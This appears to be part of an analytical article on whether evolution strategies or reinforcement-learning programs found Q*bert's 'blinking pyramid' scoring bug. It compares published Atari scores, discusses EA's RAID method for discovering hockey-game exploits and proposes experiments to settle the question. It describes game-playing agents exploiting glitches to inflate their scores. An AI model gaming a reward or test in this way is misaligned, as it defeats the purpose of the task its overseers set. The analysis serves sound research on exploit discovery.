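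The closest comparison is with OpenAI's evolution strategy, which was tested in the same experiment. OpenAI had not published Atari code for it, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote their own version with advice from Tim Salimans. They trained it on the same eight games as canonical ES, with three runs per game and the same computing time.

OpenAI's strategy generates random changes in the same way but tests each one twice, once added to the parameters and once subtracted. It then uses all the copies in the update, with weights that rise evenly from 0 for the worst to almost 1 for the best. With 798 copies, the best one carries about 0.25 percent of the total weight, compared with 8.2 percent in canonical ES, so a single lucky copy has even less influence.

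The rebuilt version never came near the blinking pyramid's scores:

| OpenAI's evolution strategy on Q\*bert | After "1 hour" | After "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle run | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Worst run | 1,250 | 4,300 |

Each policy got the same score in all 30 test games, so none triggered the bug. The best policy's score was about three and a half times what the first round is worth.

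Canonical ES found the bug in one run of three, and OpenAI's strategy found it in none of three. That is too few runs to show that canonical ES is better at finding it. If both had the same chance, a single success in six runs would come from canonical ES half the time.

Even one in three may overstate how often canonical ES finds the bug. The researchers also tried five other numbers of surviving copies, with three runs each, for a total of 18 runs on Q\*bert. They describe the bug in only one solution. If none of the other runs reached it, the rate was about 6 percent. Two evolution strategies produced only one known discovery despite a great deal of computing time, so it seems unlikely that this type of algorithm was the reason for it.

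### Q\*bert scores from other programs

An RL program had scored in the hundreds of thousands four months before the Freiburg paper. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, a variant of DQN. DQN estimates the average future reward of each action, whereas QR-DQN estimates the range of possible outcomes, for example the amount the reward will stay below 90 percent of the time. QR-DQN still picks the action with the highest average.

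The researchers tested two versions of QR-DQN. During training, QR-DQN-1 squares small prediction errors, while QR-DQN-0 treats small and large errors alike. In Q\*bert, QR-DQN-1 scored 572,510 points, more than twice the average of the canonical ES policy that found the bug. QR-DQN-0 scored 26,646.

Two other RL programs reached similar scores. Ape-X, described in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), trains one network on experience from 360 copies of the game running at once, and scored 302,391. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) lists 408,850 for R2D2, a related program, and 72,276 for its own program, MuZero, which learns to predict the game and plans ahead.

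Most RL programs scored far below this. Two close relatives of QR-DQN, IQN from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and MMDQN from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching* (2020), both scored below 30,000. So did the versions of MuZero trained for *MiniZero* (2023).

| RL program | Q\*bert score |
|---|---|
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 |
| R2D2 | 408,850 |
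| Ape-X | 302,391 |
| MuZero | 72,276 |
| MMDQN | 28,448 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 |
| IQN | 25,750 |
| MiniZero's four versions | 14,204 to 16,655 |

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists one more program that scored 157,353 and two that scored about 28,000. Programs that learned only from recordings of earlier play scored lower, between 8,297 and 14,943, in a comparison in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021).

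The papers on IQN and MMDQN also list 572,510 for QR-DQN, but this is the original figure copied into later tables, not a replication. IQN's own score comes from a single training run and MMDQN's from three, so for most of these programs nobody knows how much the Q\*bert score varies from run to run.

None of these publications seems to attribute a Q\*bert score to the blinking pyramid, and there appears to be no video or replication linking any of the high-scoring RL programs to it.

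### What a high score could mean

A very high score in Q\*bert doesn't require a bug. *Fractal AI* (2018) lists a human record of 2.4 million points. A program that plays well for long enough, or keeps luring Coily off the pyramid for 500 points each time, will also pass 100,000.

*Fractal AI* illustrates the problem. Its planning method copies the current state of the game to many "walkers" and lets them play ahead at random. Walkers that score poorly or crowd together tend to be replaced by copies of others, and the program then chooses the move that most of the remaining walkers started with. The method reached 999,975 points in Q\*bert in March 2018, weeks after the Freiburg paper. But it also reached a score limit in 15 other games out of 50, so reaching the limit in Q\*bert was not unusual. *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (2018), a later test of the same method, reported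 Q\*bert scores of only 17,950 and 22,500.

Go-Explore's searches also hit this limit in all five runs. Each run had up to 111 minutes, so it needed about 150 points per second to reach the limit. A program could earn that by finishing a first-round pyramid every 24 seconds, which may be possible without any trick.

The RL programs had less time, usually at most thirty minutes. To reach their scores at 3,625 points per pyramid, Ape-X would have had to finish a pyramid every 22 seconds, R2D2 every 16 seconds and QR-DQN-1 every 11 seconds. Eleven seconds looks very fast for a game in which the player has to visit 21 cubes, avoid enemies and wait for the bonus. Luring Coily is an even less likely explanation for QR-DQN-1's score, because the program would need a new snake every 1.6 seconds.

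The blinking pyramid would explain these averages. If a program scores 980,000 points when it triggers the bug and 25,000 when it does not, an average of 572,510 means that it triggers the bug in 57 percent of its test games. R2D2's average would require 40 percent and Ape-X's 29 percent, which is close to the Freiburg policy's 27 percent. Other mixtures of good and bad games would give the same averages, so this calculation does not show that the programs found the bug.

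Ape-X's scores from different starting positions make the bug a less obvious explanation for its Q\*bert results. The researchers tested the program both after idle steps and from "human starts", positions taken from a person's game. Human starts usually lowered the score. In Alien, it fell from 40,805 to 17,732, but in Q\*bert it rose from 302,391 to 380,152. A program that relied on a memorized route through the first pyramid should have done much worse from human starts. Either Ape-X was good at Q\*bert without the bug, or it could trigger the bug on later pyramids too, which would fit FujiSkunk's recollection of seeing something similar in ordinary play.

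QR-DQN-1 is the best candidate for having found the bug earlier, because its score is the hardest to explain by good play. This remains a suspicion without a recording of one of its games.

### Clipping, sticky actions and time limits

Clipping rewards probably doesn't keep a program from finding the blinking pyramid. The most a clipped program can get is a reward of 1 on every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with about 13 for coloring two cubes per second. Clipping removes most of the incentive to lure Coily, however. Some newer programs compress large totals instead of clipping. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes a program, Wayfarer, whose formula counts a total of 500 points about five times as much as a total of 25.

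Sticky actions should make the bug rarer, because they disturb the program's timing. They probably don't rule it out, since Glen Sampson triggered it by hand and no person can time a whole round to the exact frame. In 2020, the best score Ecoffet and colleagues could find for an RL program with sticky actions was 26,172. The three highest scores in the table above all come from tests with idle steps instead. This pattern is consistent with a bug that is harder to trigger when timing is disturbed, but the programs also differed in design and amount of training.

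The time limit affects the score more than the chance of finding the bug. With the five-minute limit that some researchers use, the blinking pyramid would still be worth about 175,000 points at the Freiburg program's scoring rate.

### Twenty runs, two tricks

A study by the game publisher Electronic Arts shows how ordinary RL behaves when a game has many exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained programs to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers normally look for the goalie's weaknesses and have to start again whenever the developers change it.

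Each program controlled one forward, using the same kinds of inputs as a person with a game controller. It could act only once every five frames, and the researchers smoothed its stick movements so that it could not win by superhuman reactions. It received a reward for each goal, and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking promising shots.

The researchers first ran ordinary RL 20 times, with a different random start each time. Nine programs learned the same snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 learned the same backhand shot from the right. Each run took 16 to 152 minutes. The developers would have had to fix these two weaknesses before they could find a third.

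The modified method, called RAID, avoids this by changing the rewards between runs:

1. Train a program until it stops improving or scores on 90 percent of its attempts.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record its average shooting position and most common type of shot.
3. Train a new program from scratch, but give it no reward for goals with the same type of shot from within two meters of that position.
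4. Repeat, adding each new strategy to the list.

In its first use, RAID found six strategies that matched exploits human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers used an older version of the game in which the exploits still worked. One experiment with 30 rounds took 48 hours, and 19 rounds produced a program that scored at least 10 percent of the time. RAID also found an unexpected way to score without shooting. This caused an error in the researchers' software, which recorded a strategy only when the program took a shot.

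Two RAID experiments with different random starts found overlapping but not identical sets of strategies, so if one run doesn't find an exploit, that doesn't show the developers have fixed it. RAID also can't tell an exploit from good play that the designers intended, so a person still has to review the results.

For Q\*bert, the 20 ordinary runs are more interesting because they show that RL can find the same exploit repeatedly without any special encouragement to explore. But the hockey programs had an easier task, since they started each attempt near the center of the rink and the small rewards led them towards the goal. In Q\*bert, no reward leads a program towards the right positions at the end of the round, and ordinary play already steadily earns points.

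### Would any strong optimizer find it?

The main reason to think any strong optimizer would find the blinking pyramid is that it gives so many points. Any method that seeks a higher score will favor the bug once it has encountered it. The trigger also isn't extremely rare, since two players apparently ran into it by accident. The RL scores from 2017 and 2018 are about what one would expect if some programs had found it.

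A better player isn't necessarily more likely to encounter the bug in the first place. If ChildOfCv's theory is correct, Coily has to be right above Q\*bert when the round ends, and Q\*bert then has to wait. A program that learns to keep away from Coily and move on quickly will seldom meet either condition. MuZero was stronger than Ape-X and R2D2 in many games but scored much less in Q\*bert. QR-DQN-0 and IQN, both close relatives of QR-DQN-1, scored less than a twentieth as much as QR-DQN-1 did. If strength were enough, these programs should have found the bug too.

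Chance therefore seems to matter more than the choice between an evolution strategy and RL. There is no evidence that RL could not have found the bug, and it probably could have. Even a strong optimizer might miss it in a single training run, but discovery becomes much more likely over many runs with a variety of methods. A search with saved states should have the best chance, since it needs to encounter the bug only once.

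### An experiment that would decide

The easiest check would be to retrain QR-DQN-1 on Q\*bert and record the reward at every step. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* puts the training time for one game at about a week on one graphics processor. The three explanations would produce different reward patterns. Ordinary play gives small rewards and then a large bonus, luring Coily gives the same reward repeatedly, and the blinking pyramid gives an almost unbroken stream of points after the last cube has changed color. A few minutes of video would also distinguish them. A negative result from one run would prove little, because the new program might miss what the original found.

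A proper comparison needs many runs of each method, with the same settings and number of frames, and an automatic detector. The detector could flag any game in which the score rises by more than 10,000 points between the last cube of one pyramid and the start of the next. As in the load-testing study, the researchers would know in advance what to look for and could count how often each program triggered the bug.

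Researchers testing other algorithms should record when each run first triggered the bug, whether it did so more often afterwards, and how often the final policy did it in tests. These measurements correspond to reaching the situation, counting the points and keeping the behavior. If a method finds the bug in a third of its runs, the chance that eight runs all miss it is (2/3)⁸, or about 4 percent. Eight runs of canonical ES at the Freiburg scale would take 32,000 processor-hours. If the true rate is closer to one in 18, researchers would need more than 50 runs for the same confidence.

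Repeating the runs with sticky actions would test how fragile the Q\*bert trick is. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero's average score across all the games barely changed when researchers trained and tested it with sticky actions. If a program's score fell sharply in Q\*bert but not in other games, the program probably relied on exact timing.

The researchers could also use a recording of Sampson's moves to start every method from a saved state a few seconds before the glitch. According to Kotaku, players have already reproduced the bug in tool-assisted runs, which would supply the exact inputs. If RL and the evolution strategies all learned the trick from there, the difference between them would be in their ability to reach that state. If the evolution strategies learned it and RL did not, that would support the 2018 reports.
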